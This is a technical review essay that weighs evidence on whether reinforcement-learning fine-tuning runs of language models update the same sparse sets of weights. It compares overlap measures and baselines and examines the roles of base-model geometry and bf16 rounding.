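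The third pair starts from a different base model, Eurus-2-7B-SFT. Mukherjee and colleagues trained one model in the pair with DPO and took the other, Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, from a public release. Because the base model changes between the second and third rows of the table, the rows can't show how much overlap a pair loses as more of the training setup changes. Each row also covers only one pair of runs, so the table can't show how much the overlap would vary from one pair of seeds to another.

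The baseline also has the weakness of treating the whole model as one pool of weights. If both runs concentrate their changes in the same matrices, they will overlap more than the baseline predicts, even when the positions within each matrix are random. Suppose both runs changed 50% of the weights in the same half of the matrices and 23.4% in the other half. The overall density would still be 36.7%, but the expected overlap would rise from 36.7% to 41.5%. Mukherjee and colleagues find similar densities in nearly all matrices, apart from the small layer normalisation weights, so the corrected baseline is probably no higher than 41.5%, well below 60%.

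*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (Balashov, 2025) reports the same results but adds no evidence. It gives the same overlaps to the decimal for all three pairs, with the same two seeds, and credits them to the paper that introduced LoRA. Independent runs would be very unlikely to reproduce every figure so exactly. Balashov also swaps the two sparsities in the data comparison, which makes that row impossible because the weights changed in both runs would then make up 3.9% of the model when calculated from run A's overlap but 24.6% when calculated from run B's.

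### Five models trained from one base

Zhu and colleagues compare five public RLVR models that all start from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. DeepScaleR trained on mathematics, DeepCoder and Archer-Code on programming, and two versions of NV-ProRL on a mixture of subjects. The second version of NV-ProRL used the Reinforce++ algorithm, and the other four models used GRPO.

Their masks include every weight whose stored bf16 value changed. For each matrix they computed the Jaccard index between every two of the five models, which makes ten pairs, and took the average. They give the results for the 13th block of the network:

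| Matrix | Chance baseline | Average Jaccard index | Excess over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output projection | 0.373 | 0.552 | 0.179 |
| Key projection | 0.413 | 0.580 | 0.167 |
| Query projection | 0.430 | 0.580 | 0.150 |
| MLP gate | 0.437 | 0.575 | 0.138 |
| MLP up | 0.443 | 0.578 | 0.135 |
| MLP down | 0.453 | 0.585 | 0.132 |
| Value projection | 0.467 | 0.597 | 0.130 |

The excess is similar in all seven matrices. Zhu and colleagues calculate the baseline separately for each matrix, so differences in density between matrices can't produce the excess, though differences within a matrix still could.

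A Jaccard index of 0.58 means that, of the positions that changed in at least one of two runs, 58% changed in both and 42% in only one. Zhu and colleagues call the similarity strong evidence for a "deterministic, non-random optimization bias". The comparison with chance supports "non-random", at least if the alternative is uniform placement, but not "deterministic", since a large share of the positions change in only one run of any pair.

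#### Consensus maps

To see where the runs agree, Zhu and colleagues calculate a consensus ratio for every position in a matrix. If $M^{(r)}_{ij}$ is 1 when run $r$ changed the weight in row $i$ and column $j$, and 0 otherwise, the ratio over $R$ runs is

$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} M^{(r)}_{ij}$$

With five runs, the fraction of runs that changed a given weight can be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, where 1 means that all five runs changed it.

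The maps show bands of high or low ratios, which are whole rows in the query, key and value projections and whole columns in the output projection. So at least part of the overlap between runs comes from changes being concentrated in the same rows and columns. If two runs changed the same share of each row but at random positions within it, their overlap would still exceed the uniform baseline. A baseline that kept each row's and column's density fixed would show how much of the overlap comes from changing the same individual weights.

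Similar stripes appear in one Llama model and one Mistral model. Zhu and colleagues plot only one update mask for each, so the plots show that changes cluster in other model families too, but not that repeated runs would change the same weights.

#### Stability during training

Zhu and colleagues also followed one run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model and measured the share of changed weights in each row and column of the 13th attention block after 240, 720 and 1,200 optimiser updates. The total number of changed weights grew, but the peaks and troughs in the share stayed in the same rows of the query projection and the same columns of the output projection. These peaks and troughs lined up with the bands in the five-model maps. The shares showed no clear pattern across the columns of the query projection or the rows of the output projection.

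Some of this stability is expected, because the three measurements come from a single run and changes made early often remain in later checkpoints. The match with the five-model maps is stronger evidence, since the other models were trained differently. The measurements also cover a fairly short period. At four optimiser updates per training step, 1,200 updates amount to 300 steps, whereas NV-ProRL was trained for more than 3,000.

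#### Whether the five models are independent

The average Jaccard index treats the five models as separate runs, and Zhu and colleagues write that the runs use disjoint data. Their list of models casts doubt on this. It labels the data for both versions of NV-ProRL "Mixed" and describes it identically, as mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Two other models trained on code and one on mathematics, which are also in the mixture. The datasets could cover the same subjects without sharing problems, but the list doesn't establish that no problems are shared.

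Zhu and colleagues list the distilled model as the base of both versions of NV-ProRL and don't discuss how the two are related. If the second version was trained starting from the first, it would keep most of the first version's changes, and their overlap wouldn't be evidence that separate runs change the same weights.

However, one such pair couldn't account for the whole result. In the query projection, the ten pairs have an average Jaccard index of 0.58. Even if the two NV-ProRL masks were identical, with an index of 1, the other nine pairs would average (5.8 − 1)/9, or 0.53. The chance level for those nine is about 0.42, so the excess over chance would shrink by about a quarter.

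### Separating the effects of data and seed

A cleaner test of the effect of data would start several runs from one base model and change only the training data. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) describes five GRPO runs that come close to this. Each started from the same fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B-Base, and there was one run each for mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and agent tasks (which involve calling tools). All five ran for 400 steps, with the same batch size and the same number of generated answers per question. The datasets came from different collections and had between about 10,000 and 22,000 examples.

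Comparing the update masks of such runs would test whether overlap persists when the subject changes, and the runs would differ less in training setup than the five public models do. But with only one run per subject, the comparison couldn't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the seed. That would require training at least two runs on each dataset and comparing the overlap within a dataset to the overlap between datasets. If the two were equal, the choice of data would have no effect on which weights change.

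In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RLVR twice without altering the model beforehand, which is close to a seed comparison. They plot the overlap between these two runs layer by layer as a control and describe it as high, but don't give a number in the text.

### Putting the results on one scale

In the seed comparison, 36.7% of the model's weights changed with seed 42, and 60.5% of those also changed with seed 123. The weights changed in both runs were therefore 22.2% of the model, 8.7 percentage points more than the 13.5% expected by chance. Another 14.5% changed only with seed 42, and about as many changed only with seed 123. So more weights changed in exactly one run (29%) than in both, even though the runs differed only in their seed.

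To compare pairs with different densities, one can treat each mask as a list of ones and zeros and calculate the correlation between the two lists:

$$\phi = \frac{c - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}$$

The numerator of $\phi$ is the overlap in excess of chance. The denominator adjusts for the variance of the masks, which is higher when a mask contains about half of the weights than when it contains almost none or almost all of them. For the seed pair, $\phi$ is (0.222 − 0.135)/(0.367 × 0.633), or 0.38.

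Zhu and colleagues give Jaccard indices instead of the share changed in both runs, so their results need a conversion. If two runs have the same density and the chance Jaccard index is $J_0$, then

$$p = \frac{2J_0}{1+J_0}, \qquad o = \frac{2J}{1+J}, \qquad \phi = \frac{o-p}{1-p}$$

For the query projection, this gives a density of about 60%, an overlap of 73% and a correlation of 0.33. The five models' densities range from 46% to 64%, but assuming they are equal makes little difference. Calculated from each whole model's density, the chance Jaccard index averages 0.372 over the ten pairs, compared with 0.377 if every model had the average density.

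| Comparison | Density | Changed in both | By chance | Ratio to chance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 36.7%, 36.7% | 22.2% | 13.5% | 1.65 | 0.38 |
| Data | 36.7%, 14.6% | 9.8% | 5.4% | 1.83 | 0.26 |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 12.9%, 23.0% | 7.6% | 3.0% | 2.57 | 0.33 |
| Five models, output projection | about 54% | 38.7% | 29.5% | 1.31 | 0.37 |
| Five models, query projection | about 60% | 44.2% | 36.2% | 1.22 | 0.33 |
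| Five models, MLP down | about 62% | 46.0% | 38.9% | 1.18 | 0.30 |

The correlations for the other four matrices are also between 0.30 and 0.37. If the two versions of NV-ProRL had identical masks, the correlation for the other nine pairs in the query projection would be about 0.25.

The ratio to chance gives a misleading ranking because it can't exceed one divided by the larger density, which tends to make sparse masks look more consistent than dense ones. By that measure, the pair that differs in seed, data and algorithm agrees the most and the five public models agree the least. But the ratio could reach 4.3 for the DPO and PRIME pair, and only about 1.7 for the query projection of the five models, even if their masks were identical.

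The correlation is less sensitive to density, but it can reach 1 only if the two masks are the same size. In the data comparison, one run changed 36.7% of the weights and the other 14.6%, so the correlation could be at most 0.54, even if the larger mask contained all of the smaller one. The observed 0.26 is 48% of that maximum. The pair that differs in everything reaches 47% of its own maximum, and the seed pair reaches 38%. The data pair has the lowest correlation of the three but comes closest to its maximum, so the results don't show that new data changes the mask more than a new seed does.

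The masks of the five public models correlate almost as strongly as those of two runs that differ only in seed, even though the five models differ in data, training length and sometimes algorithm. This fits the claim by Zhu and colleagues that the base model largely determines which weights change. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two results come from separate papers that used different base models and different rules for counting a weight as changed.

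The correlation also has a simple interpretation if one imagines that every weight has its own fixed probability of changing in a run. Write $\pi_i$ for the probability for weight $i$. For independent runs with the same density,

$$\phi = \frac{\text{Var}(\pi)}{p(1-p)}$$

A correlation of 0.38 then means that 38% of the variation in whether a weight changes comes from stable differences between weights, and 62% comes from the particular run. In the seed pair, the weights' probabilities of changing would have a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points around the average of 36.7%. Some weights are much more likely to change than others, but the correlation could be this high even if no weight changed in every run.

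### Supervised fine-tuning

Mask overlap is nearly useless for comparing ordinary SFT runs, because almost every weight changes. The SFT version of Tulu-3-8B left only 6.8% of the weights unchanged under the $10^{-5}$ rule, a density of 93.2%. A second run with the same density would overlap with it by 93.2% by chance. If the two masks had the same correlation as the seed pair, 0.38, the overlap would rise only to about 95.8%. An overlap of 96% between supervised runs would therefore reflect the same correlation as an overlap of 60% between reinforcement learning runs.

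The same problem affects comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning. An SFT mask that includes 93% of the model will include about 93% of any reinforcement learning mask by chance, so that overlap wouldn't suggest that the two methods use the same weights.

Comparing the unchanged weights would be more informative. In the example above, 6.8% of the weights unchanged in one run would also be unchanged in the other by chance, while a correlation of 0.38 would raise this to about 42%. Another option is to compare only the weights that moved the most, such as the top 5% in each run, which gives masks of equal size whatever the training method. Neither Mukherjee and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues compare the masks of two supervised runs from one base model, so their finding of above-chance overlap applies to reinforcement learning and DPO and leaves open whether supervised runs are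 less consistent.

*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compares the directions of updates across seeds, rather than the positions of the changed weights, and includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) runs. It uses singular value decomposition, which breaks an update matrix into a sum of simple patterns ordered by size, each with its own direction in the layer's output. The paper measures how much the spaces spanned by the 16 largest patterns of two updates overlap, where 1 means that the spaces coincide. For two SFT runs with different seeds, the average overlap was 0.32 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.51 in SmolLM2-360M, compared with 0.04 and 0.02 for random spaces. For two DPO runs of the Qwen model, it was 0.28.

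So supervised runs also have something in common across seeds, and on this measure the Qwen model's SFT runs are at least as similar to each other as its DPO runs. The data matters more on this measure than the mask comparisons might suggest. For SmolLM2, runs on different data scored 0.12 to 0.13, while runs on the same data with a different seed scored 0.34 to 0.51. These scores don't measure mask overlap, because two updates can have the same main directions without changing the same set of positions. They also ignore sign, so an update and its exact opposite would score 1.

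### Weights that change in every run

The most direct measure of a shared core is the number of weights that change in every run. Neither Mukherjee and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues report it. Mukherjee and colleagues describe about 20% of the weights as "consistently updated", but these are the weights that differ from their starting values at the end of a single PRIME run.

Overlap between pairs of runs can't replace this count. Two simple models reproduce the seed comparison equally well. In one, 17.9% of the weights change in every run, and each of the others has a 22.9% chance of changing. In the other, no weight is certain to change. Instead, 39.3% of the weights never change, and each of the rest has a 60.5% chance. Both models give a density of 36.7% and have 22.2% of the weights changed in both of two runs, but they give very different results for more runs:

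| | Changed in both of 2 runs | Changed in all of 5 runs | Changed in all of 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some weights always change | 22.2% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| Some weights never change, none always do | 22.2% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| Uniform chance | 13.5% | 0.7% | less than 0.01% |

The first model has a core in the ordinary sense. In the second, runs share only a set of weights that they leave unchanged, and the overlap among the changed weights shrinks towards zero as more runs are added. Neither model is realistic, since real weights probably have a range of probabilities of being changed, but they show that a 60% overlap between two runs is compatible with a large core or with none.

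The five public models could help to separate these possibilities. Given the average overlap in the query projection of the 13th block, about 34% of its weights would be in all five masks if the first possibility is right and about 17% if the second is, compared with 8% by chance. Zhu and colleagues have the data to calculate the actual figure, which is the share of positions with a ratio of 1 in their consensus maps, but they publish the maps as images and do not state it. Because the models are public, anyone could calculate this share for the whole network, and could repeat the count with only one version of NV-ProRL to remove the doubt about independence.

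## Why the same positions recur

At least three things could explain why separate runs change many of the same weights. The runs may learn the same thing and store it in the same place. The structure of the base model may lead every run to change the same positions, whatever the run trains the model to do. Or the runs may update weights throughout the model, but bf16 rounding hides the changes to large weights and not to small ones, and the small weights are the same in every run.

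In both the steering and rounding explanations, the overlap comes from the base model, since rounding depends on the size of each weight, which the base model sets. If the base model steers the runs, the optimiser moves some weights further than others. If rounding is responsible, the optimiser might move all weights about equally far, and the mask would only show which ones were small enough for the change to survive rounding.

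### Shared learning

The masks of the five public models, some trained on mathematics and some on code, correlate with each other about as strongly as the masks of two runs that differ only in seed. If runs overlapped because they learn the same thing, runs that teach different skills should overlap less, so this is some evidence against shared learning as the main explanation.

*Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) compares reinforcement learning runs on different subjects by neuron rather than by individual weight. A neuron here is one of the intermediate numbers inside the feed-forward part of a layer, together with the weights that lead into and out of it. In each layer, the experimenters selected the 10% of neurons that had changed most in each run. The average Jaccard index was below 0.19 for every pair of subjects, compared with about 0.05 by chance, so any two runs shared on average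 at most about a third of their most-changed neurons. Rounding should matter less here, because each neuron combines thousands of weights. But the paper doesn't compare two runs on the same subject, so it isn't clear whether the difference in subject keeps the overlap low or whether any two runs would differ this much.

### The three-gate theory

Zhu and colleagues attribute the recurring positions to the base model. In their three-gate theory, reinforcement learning takes short steps, the base model's geometry turns those steps away from its most important directions, and rounding hides the smallest changes.

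The first gate limits how much the model's behaviour can change in one step. The theory measures this with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Zhu and colleagues imagine an ideal improved policy that shifts probability towards answers with a high reward:

$$\tilde q(y \mid x) \propto q(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer, $R$ is its reward, $q$ is a reference policy, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the ideal policy closer to the reference. They assume that an update fits the model to this ideal policy as closely as possible. For a small enough update from $\theta$ to $\theta^+$, it follows that

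$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\theta^+} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \;\le\; (1+o(1))\, D_{\text{KL}}(\tilde q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's distribution over answers and $o(1)$ is a correction that vanishes as the ideal policy gets closer to the model. In other words, the model moves about as far as the ideal policy was from it, at most. Some algorithms, such as DAPO, a variant of GRPO, have no explicit KL penalty. They do clip the ratio between a token's new and old probability to a range of $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$, and Zhu and colleagues argue that this limits the divergence to the order of $\varepsilon^2$ when steps are small.

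A limit on behaviour then gives a limit on the weights. For a small update $\Delta$, the KL divergence is approximately $\tfrac12\Delta^{\mathsf T}F\Delta$. The matrix $F$, called the Fisher information, measures how sharply the model's output probabilities respond when the weights move, which is a kind of curvature. If the divergence is at most $K$ and the curvature is at least $\mu$ in every direction that the update uses, then to a close approximation

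$$\lVert\Delta\rVert_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{2K/\mu}$$

Suppose a model has two weights, with curvatures of 100 and 1, and each step is limited to a divergence of 0.005. If only one weight moves, the first can change by up to 0.01 and the second by up to 0.1, so the weight with lower curvature can move ten times as far.

The second gate concerns the base model's weight matrices. The sizes of the patterns that singular value decomposition finds in a matrix $W_0$ are its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ The input and output directions of the $k$ largest patterns span the principal subspaces. A standard result, Wedin's theorem, limits the angle $\Theta$ by which an update $\Delta W$ can turn them:

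$$\sin\Theta \;\le\; \frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2}{\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}}$$

where $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2$ is the largest singular value of the update. If the gap between $\sigma_k$ and $\sigma_{k+1}$ is 0.5 and the update's largest singular value is 0.01, the subspaces turn by at most about 1.1 degrees. No singular value can change by more than $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2$ either. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning preserves the base model's main structure and favours directions of low curvature.

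The third gate is bf16 rounding. According to Zhu and colleagues, it amplifies an existing tendency for updates to fall on certain positions, which makes the updates look sparse.

The formulas support less than the theory claims, because they limit the size of an update but don't determine which positions change. A small enough update would satisfy them all even if it were scattered at random or came from supervised training. Low curvature allows larger changes but doesn't cause them. The derivation also leaves out the optimiser, and Adam gives most weights steps of similar size whatever their curvature.

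The bound on the weights is also weaker in the case the theory describes, because if updates use directions of low curvature, $\mu$ is small and $\sqrt{2K/\mu}$ is large. The bounds apply to one step at a time, so the permitted distance adds up over thousands of steps. Whether reinforcement learning avoids certain positions is therefore an empirical question.

### Spectral drift

Zhu and colleagues compared singular values and principal subspaces before and after training, in models based on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and the 1.5-billion-parameter base. RLVR barely changed either, while SFT changed both considerably more. Shen, Li and colleagues repeated the tests on Qwen3-8B in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026). They also tested on-policy distillation (OPD), in which the model writes its own answers and a stronger teacher model gives feedback on every token. In a representative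 layer, the principal subspaces turned by more than 10 degrees under SFT, about 1 degree under OPD and less than 0.5 degrees under RLVR. The normalised drift in singular values was on the order of $10^{-3}$ under SFT, $10^{-4}$ under OPD and $10^{-5}$ under RLVR.

These differences partly reflect the size of the updates. The normalised drift of a matrix can't exceed the size of its update relative to the matrix, so a run that changes the weights very little must have a small drift. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports both quantities for 13 pairs of base and trained models, so drift can be roughly corrected for update size. DeepScaleR, an RLVR model, has an update of 0.0725% of the size of the weights and a drift of 0.0020%, or about 2.8% of the update. An SFT run from the same base has an update of 0.828% and a drift of 0.0178%, or about 2.2% of the update.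 The RLVR model therefore drifted slightly more relative to the size of its update.

Another RLVR model, JustRL, has an update of 0.497% and a drift of 0.204%, more than ten times the drift of either SFT run from that base, so RLVR doesn't always preserve the singular values. Yu and colleagues describe JustRL's changes as unusually large and dense. The ratios of drift to update size are approximate because the update size covers the whole model, while the drift is a median over its matrices.

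### Principal and low-magnitude weights

Zhu and colleagues use principal weights to see which positions the runs avoid. These are the weights at the positions where $W_0^{(k)}$, an approximation of a base matrix that keeps only its $k$ largest patterns, has its largest entries. The idea comes from a 2025 paper on supervised fine-tuning, *Lift the Veil for the Truth*, in which Liu and colleagues found that disturbing these weights badly damages a model's reasoning. Zhu and colleagues use them as a stand-in for directions of high curvature, which would take too much computation to measure directly.

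A weight can be principal without being large. For example,

$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix}4.8 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 4.2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 2\\ 2 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.8 & -1.6\\ -1.6 & 3.2\end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix on the right is the larger pattern, with a singular value of 5, compared with 4 for the second. Based on the larger pattern alone, the two weights of 0.4 score 2, and the weight of 4.2 scores only 1. Still, principal weights tend to be larger than average, because the approximation is one of the parts that add up to the full weight.

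The second mask Zhu and colleagues use contains the low-magnitude weights, the fixed share of weights closest to zero. A mask that covers a share $\alpha$ of a matrix should contain a share $\alpha$ of the changed weights by chance. Zhu and colleagues find that RLVR updates overlap with the principal weights less than chance would predict, and with the low-magnitude weights more. Many of the principal weights that did change were also low-magnitude. When Zhu and colleagues removed the low-magnitude weights from the principal mask, its overlap with the updates fell further.

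They read these results as evidence that RLVR avoids principal weights, but the overlap would fall even if the optimiser updated principal weights like any others. Removing the low-magnitude weights leaves larger ones, and rounding hides changes to larger weights more often. A fairer test would compare principal and non-principal weights of the same size.

Yu and colleagues measured both overlaps for their 13 pairs, with masks that cover 10% of each matrix, so chance is 10%. These are some of their results, with the models in order of how many weights stayed unchanged:

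| Trained model | Method | Unchanged | Changes in principal mask | Changes in low-magnitude mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen, first SFT run | SFT | 26.6% | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| R1-Qwen, second SFT run | SFT | 29.0% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| JustRL | RLVR | 34.7% | 8.4% | 14.4% |
| R1-Qwen, JustRL teacher | OPD | 69.8% | 5.8% | 22.6% |
| DeepScaleR | RLVR | 77.9% | 5.3% | 29.7% |
| R1-Qwen, DeepScaleR teacher | OPD | 83.0% | 5.0% | 36.7% |
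| Qwen2.5-VL | RLVR | 88.0% | 4.7% | 38.3% |

The overlaps follow the share of unchanged weights more closely than they follow the training method. JustRL is an RLVR model, but it changed about as many weights as the SFT runs, and its overlaps are close to theirs. Rounding would produce this pattern, because small updates survive rounding mainly on small weights, while larger updates change weights of every size.

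The table also casts doubt on the claim by Zhu and colleagues that SFT targets principal weights. Both SFT runs changed principal weights slightly less often than expected by chance. In the SFT run by Shen and colleagues, though, about 93% of the weights changed, so no mask could have differed much from chance.

### Single steps and the principal subspaces

A finished model shows only the sum of all its training steps. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GCPO*, examined the steps one at a time, citing the work of Shen and colleagues among earlier evidence that updates lie mostly outside the principal subspaces. They split each step into a part that is at right angles to the principal subspaces on both the input and the output side, and a remainder that overlaps at least one of them. If $E_{OO}$ is the squared size of the first part and $E$ that of the whole step, the overlap is

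$$O = 1 - \frac{E_{OO}}{E}$$

They also derive the overlap expected of a step in a completely random direction, for a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns:

$$O_{\text{null}} = 1 - \frac{(m-k)(n-k)}{mn}$$

During GRPO training, an average of 93.8% of the squared step size lay outside the principal subspaces in Qwen3-8B and 97.7% in GLM4-9B. Yang and colleagues take this as agreement with the earlier finding. But even a random step would lie mostly outside a small subspace. Their own training method uses $k = 8$, and for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, 99.6% of a random step's squared size would then lie outside. If their measurement used the same $k$, the training steps were more aligned with the principal subspaces than random steps would be, rather than avoiding them.

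The overlap also spiked occasionally. In the runs that Yang and colleagues show, sustained or repeated spikes often came before accuracy fell. To test whether the overlap itself does harm, they took one GRPO update of Qwen3-8B, trained on a tool-use task, and enlarged the part in the principal subspaces while keeping the total size of each layer's update the same. Accuracy fell steadily as that part grew, but enlarging a random part of the update did much less damage. Removing the part in the principal subspaces raised accuracy above the original 56.9%.

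They then trained models with low-rank updates confined to the space outside the principal subspaces. On a mathematics test, GLM4-9B scored 74.6% with this constraint, 72.3% with unconstrained low-rank updates, and 62.6% with updates confined to the principal subspaces. The principal directions therefore seem sensitive, as assumed in the three-gate theory. But ordinary training sometimes changes weights along these directions, so the base model doesn't reliably keep updates out of them. The experiments concern directions within a matrix and don't test why runs change the same individual positions.

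### Rounding and weight size

The number format strongly affects which changes are visible. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined GRPO training of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Between consecutive weight synchronisations, about 99.5% of the float32 weights changed. Rounding to FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than bf16, left 2.43% visible, compared with 0.61% for bf16 and 0.07% for an 8-bit format.

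The extra changes visible in FP16 should be on weights too large for their changes to show in bf16. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a median weight size of 0.025. A weight of that size must move by 0.000061 to register a change in bf16 and by 0.0000076 in FP16. Because the FP16 threshold is eight times lower, the same movement registers on weights up to about eight times as large. One Adam step moves a weight by about 0.000001, and after four steps, 1.16% of the weights had changed in bf16 and 9.21% in FP16.

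The rounding threshold also predicts the share of weights that change at each step. For Qwen3-1.7B, *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) predicted a share of 0.3% to 0.7% from the step sizes measured in training, and measured 0.4% to 0.5%.

A weight's size affects overlap even with the float32 master copy, which Zhu and colleagues cite as evidence that rounding isn't the full explanation. The weight's total movement over a run must still exceed a threshold that grows with its size. Miahi and Belilovsky report that in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 5% of the weights are smaller than 0.0016 and 5% are larger than 0.0557. The threshold is more than 30 times higher for a weight of 0.0557 than for one of 0.0016.

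Rounding can also make the same positions recur within one run. Hu and colleagues find that by the tenth synchronisation, about 72% to 77% of the positions that changed had already changed at an earlier one, even though the earlier changes covered at most about 7% of the model. They describe this as a persistent "hot" set of weights. Some recurrence would be expected even without such a set, because of how rounding works. A base weight starts exactly on a bf16 value, in the middle of its rounding interval. After it crosses into the next interval, it is close to the boundary, so a small step back changes the stored value again.

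#### How much overlap size could produce

A simple calculation shows how size alone could create overlap between runs. Suppose half the weights are small and change with a probability of 0.65, and the other half are large and change with a probability of 0.08. Two runs choose independently within each half and learn nothing in common. The share of weights that change in one run is

$$\tfrac12(0.65) + \tfrac12(0.08) = 36.5\%$$

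and the share that change in both is

$$\tfrac12(0.65^2) + \tfrac12(0.08^2) = 21.4\%$$

The overlap is 21.4/36.5, or 58.8%. In the seed comparison by Mukherjee and colleagues, each run changed 36.7% of the weights and the overlap was about 60.5%.

The probabilities in this example are invented to match the seed comparison, but real differences are similar in size. In the RLVR model of Shen and colleagues, 27.8% of the weights in the mask analysis changed, and 73.5% of those were among the smallest 30% of weights. So about 68% of the small weights changed, compared with about 10.5% of the others. If a second run had the same rates and was otherwise independent, its overlap with the first would be about 53%, compared with 28% under the uniform baseline. The correlation between the two masks would be about 0.35, within the range of 0.26 to 0.38 found for separate runs. This result depends only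 on the measured rates, whatever made small weights more likely to change.

Two groups are a crude description, because size also varies within each group. A smoother version assumes that the base weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and that each run's total changes do too, with the same spread for every weight. The two runs are independent, and a change registers if it exceeds a fixed fraction of the weight's size. If the runs have densities $p$ and $q$, the share of weights that stay unchanged in both is then

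$$u = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\cos\frac{\pi p}{2}\,\cos\frac{\pi q}{2}\right)$$

and the share that change in both is $u - 1 + p + q$. For the seed comparison, with $p = q = 0.367$, this gives 23.0%, or an overlap of 62.7%.

A normal distribution approximates the weights reasonably well. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Miahi and Belilovsky measured, the 5th percentile of weight size is 0.09 times the median and the 95th is 3.1 times, compared with 0.09 and 2.9 for a normal distribution. The assumption that all changes have the same spread is less certain, though Adam makes it plausible.

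The next table compares the formula with the observed correlations. The last four rows use overlaps that Yu and colleagues report. They describe these overlaps as 2.3 to 3.1 times the level expected by chance, but their baseline accounts only for the density of each mask.

| Pair of runs | Observed correlation | Expected from size alone |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Data | 0.26 | 0.40 |
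| Seed, data and algorithm | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Five models, output projection | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Five models, query projection | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Five models, MLP down | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| R1-Qwen, RLVR and OPD | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, RLVR and OPD | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| R1-Qwen, OPD with two teachers | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| R1-Qwen, OPD on two datasets | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Weight size alone could therefore produce most of the overlap in these comparisons. This doesn't prove that it did, because the formula is idealised and another cause could lead to similar correlations. The formula probably overstates the expected values for Mukherjee and colleagues and for Yu and colleagues, whose counting rule ignores some changes to the smallest weights.

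Some of the observed correlations are higher than the formula predicts. For the five public models, the excess is about 0.05, and it could disappear if the two versions of NV-ProRL aren't independent. The largest excess is for two OPD runs that learned from the same teacher on different datasets. Both runs had to learn nearly the same behaviour, so what they learned in common might explain the excess, but this is only one pair.

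### A baseline matched on size

The uniform baseline is too weak, because a calculation that assumes no shared learning and no steering can reproduce the 60% overlap. A better baseline would be the overlap expected between runs that have the same bias toward small weights but are otherwise independent.

To compute it, one sorts the base weights of each matrix into narrow bands by size, with boundaries at the powers of two, where the bf16 gap changes. If band $b$ contains a share $n_b$ of the weights, and the two runs change shares $p_b$ and $q_b$ of that band, the expected share changed in both is

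$$c_0 = \sum_b n_b\, p_b\, q_b$$

Any overlap beyond $c_0$ must have a cause other than size.

The baseline should also allow for the bands of active rows and columns in the consensus maps. One could estimate, separately for each run, the probability $\pi_{ij}$ that the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ changes:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{ij}}{1-\pi_{ij}} = r_i + s_j + f(|W_{0,ij}|)$$

Here $r_i$ and $s_j$ describe how active each row and column is, and $f$ describes the effect of size. Multiplying the two runs' probabilities at each position and averaging over positions gives the expected share of positions changed in both runs.

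It would be best to report the size-matched figure both with and without the row and column terms. An attention head occupies a block of rows in the query projection, so if every run changed the same few heads, the row terms would absorb that agreement and could hide a real shared core. Some of the row pattern might also come from size, if certain rows contain smaller weights.

We found no published overlap figure with a size-matched baseline. The five public models would be enough to compute one, because the calculation needs only their stored weights.

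A more direct test could use the float32 copies of the weights that training software keeps. One could rank these weights by how far they moved, take the top 5% from each of two runs, and check whether the selections overlap by more than the 5% expected by chance. Rounding the stored model would not affect these rankings. An overlap close to 5% would mean that the agreement between bf16 masks comes from rounding. A much higher overlap would mean that the optimiser moves the same weights furthest in both runs, because of either steering or shared learning.

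### Rotating and shuffling the heads

Zhu and colleagues also tried to test the role of geometry directly. They altered the attention layers of Qwen3-4B-Base in two ways, without changing what the model computes.

The first is a rotation. Within each attention head, they multiplied the value projection by a matrix $R$ and applied the matching change to the output projection:

$$W_v' = W_v R, \qquad W_o' = W_o R, \qquad RR^{\mathsf T} = I$$

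In this notation the layer applies the transpose of $W_o$, so the second rotation undoes the first and the layer's output stays the same. The second change is a permutation that reorders the heads. It moves each head's weights together in all four attention matrices, so the output again stays the same. Layer 20 received both changes, and layer 25 received only the rotation.

Zhu and colleagues then trained the altered model with RLVR and compared its update mask with that of a run from the original model. In the altered layers, 20 and 25, the overlap fell to a level they describe as random in the main text and "sub-random" in an appendix. The overlap stayed high in the other layers, and it was high in every layer between two runs from the original model. They call this strong causal evidence that the shared positions come from the base model's geometry.

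We would expect this result under any of the three explanations. A permutation moves a head to different rows and columns. If the task depends on that head in every run, the changes move with it. If small weights change because of rounding, the small weights move too. Either way, the two masks now have unrelated weights at the same original positions, so their overlap falls regardless of what caused the changes.

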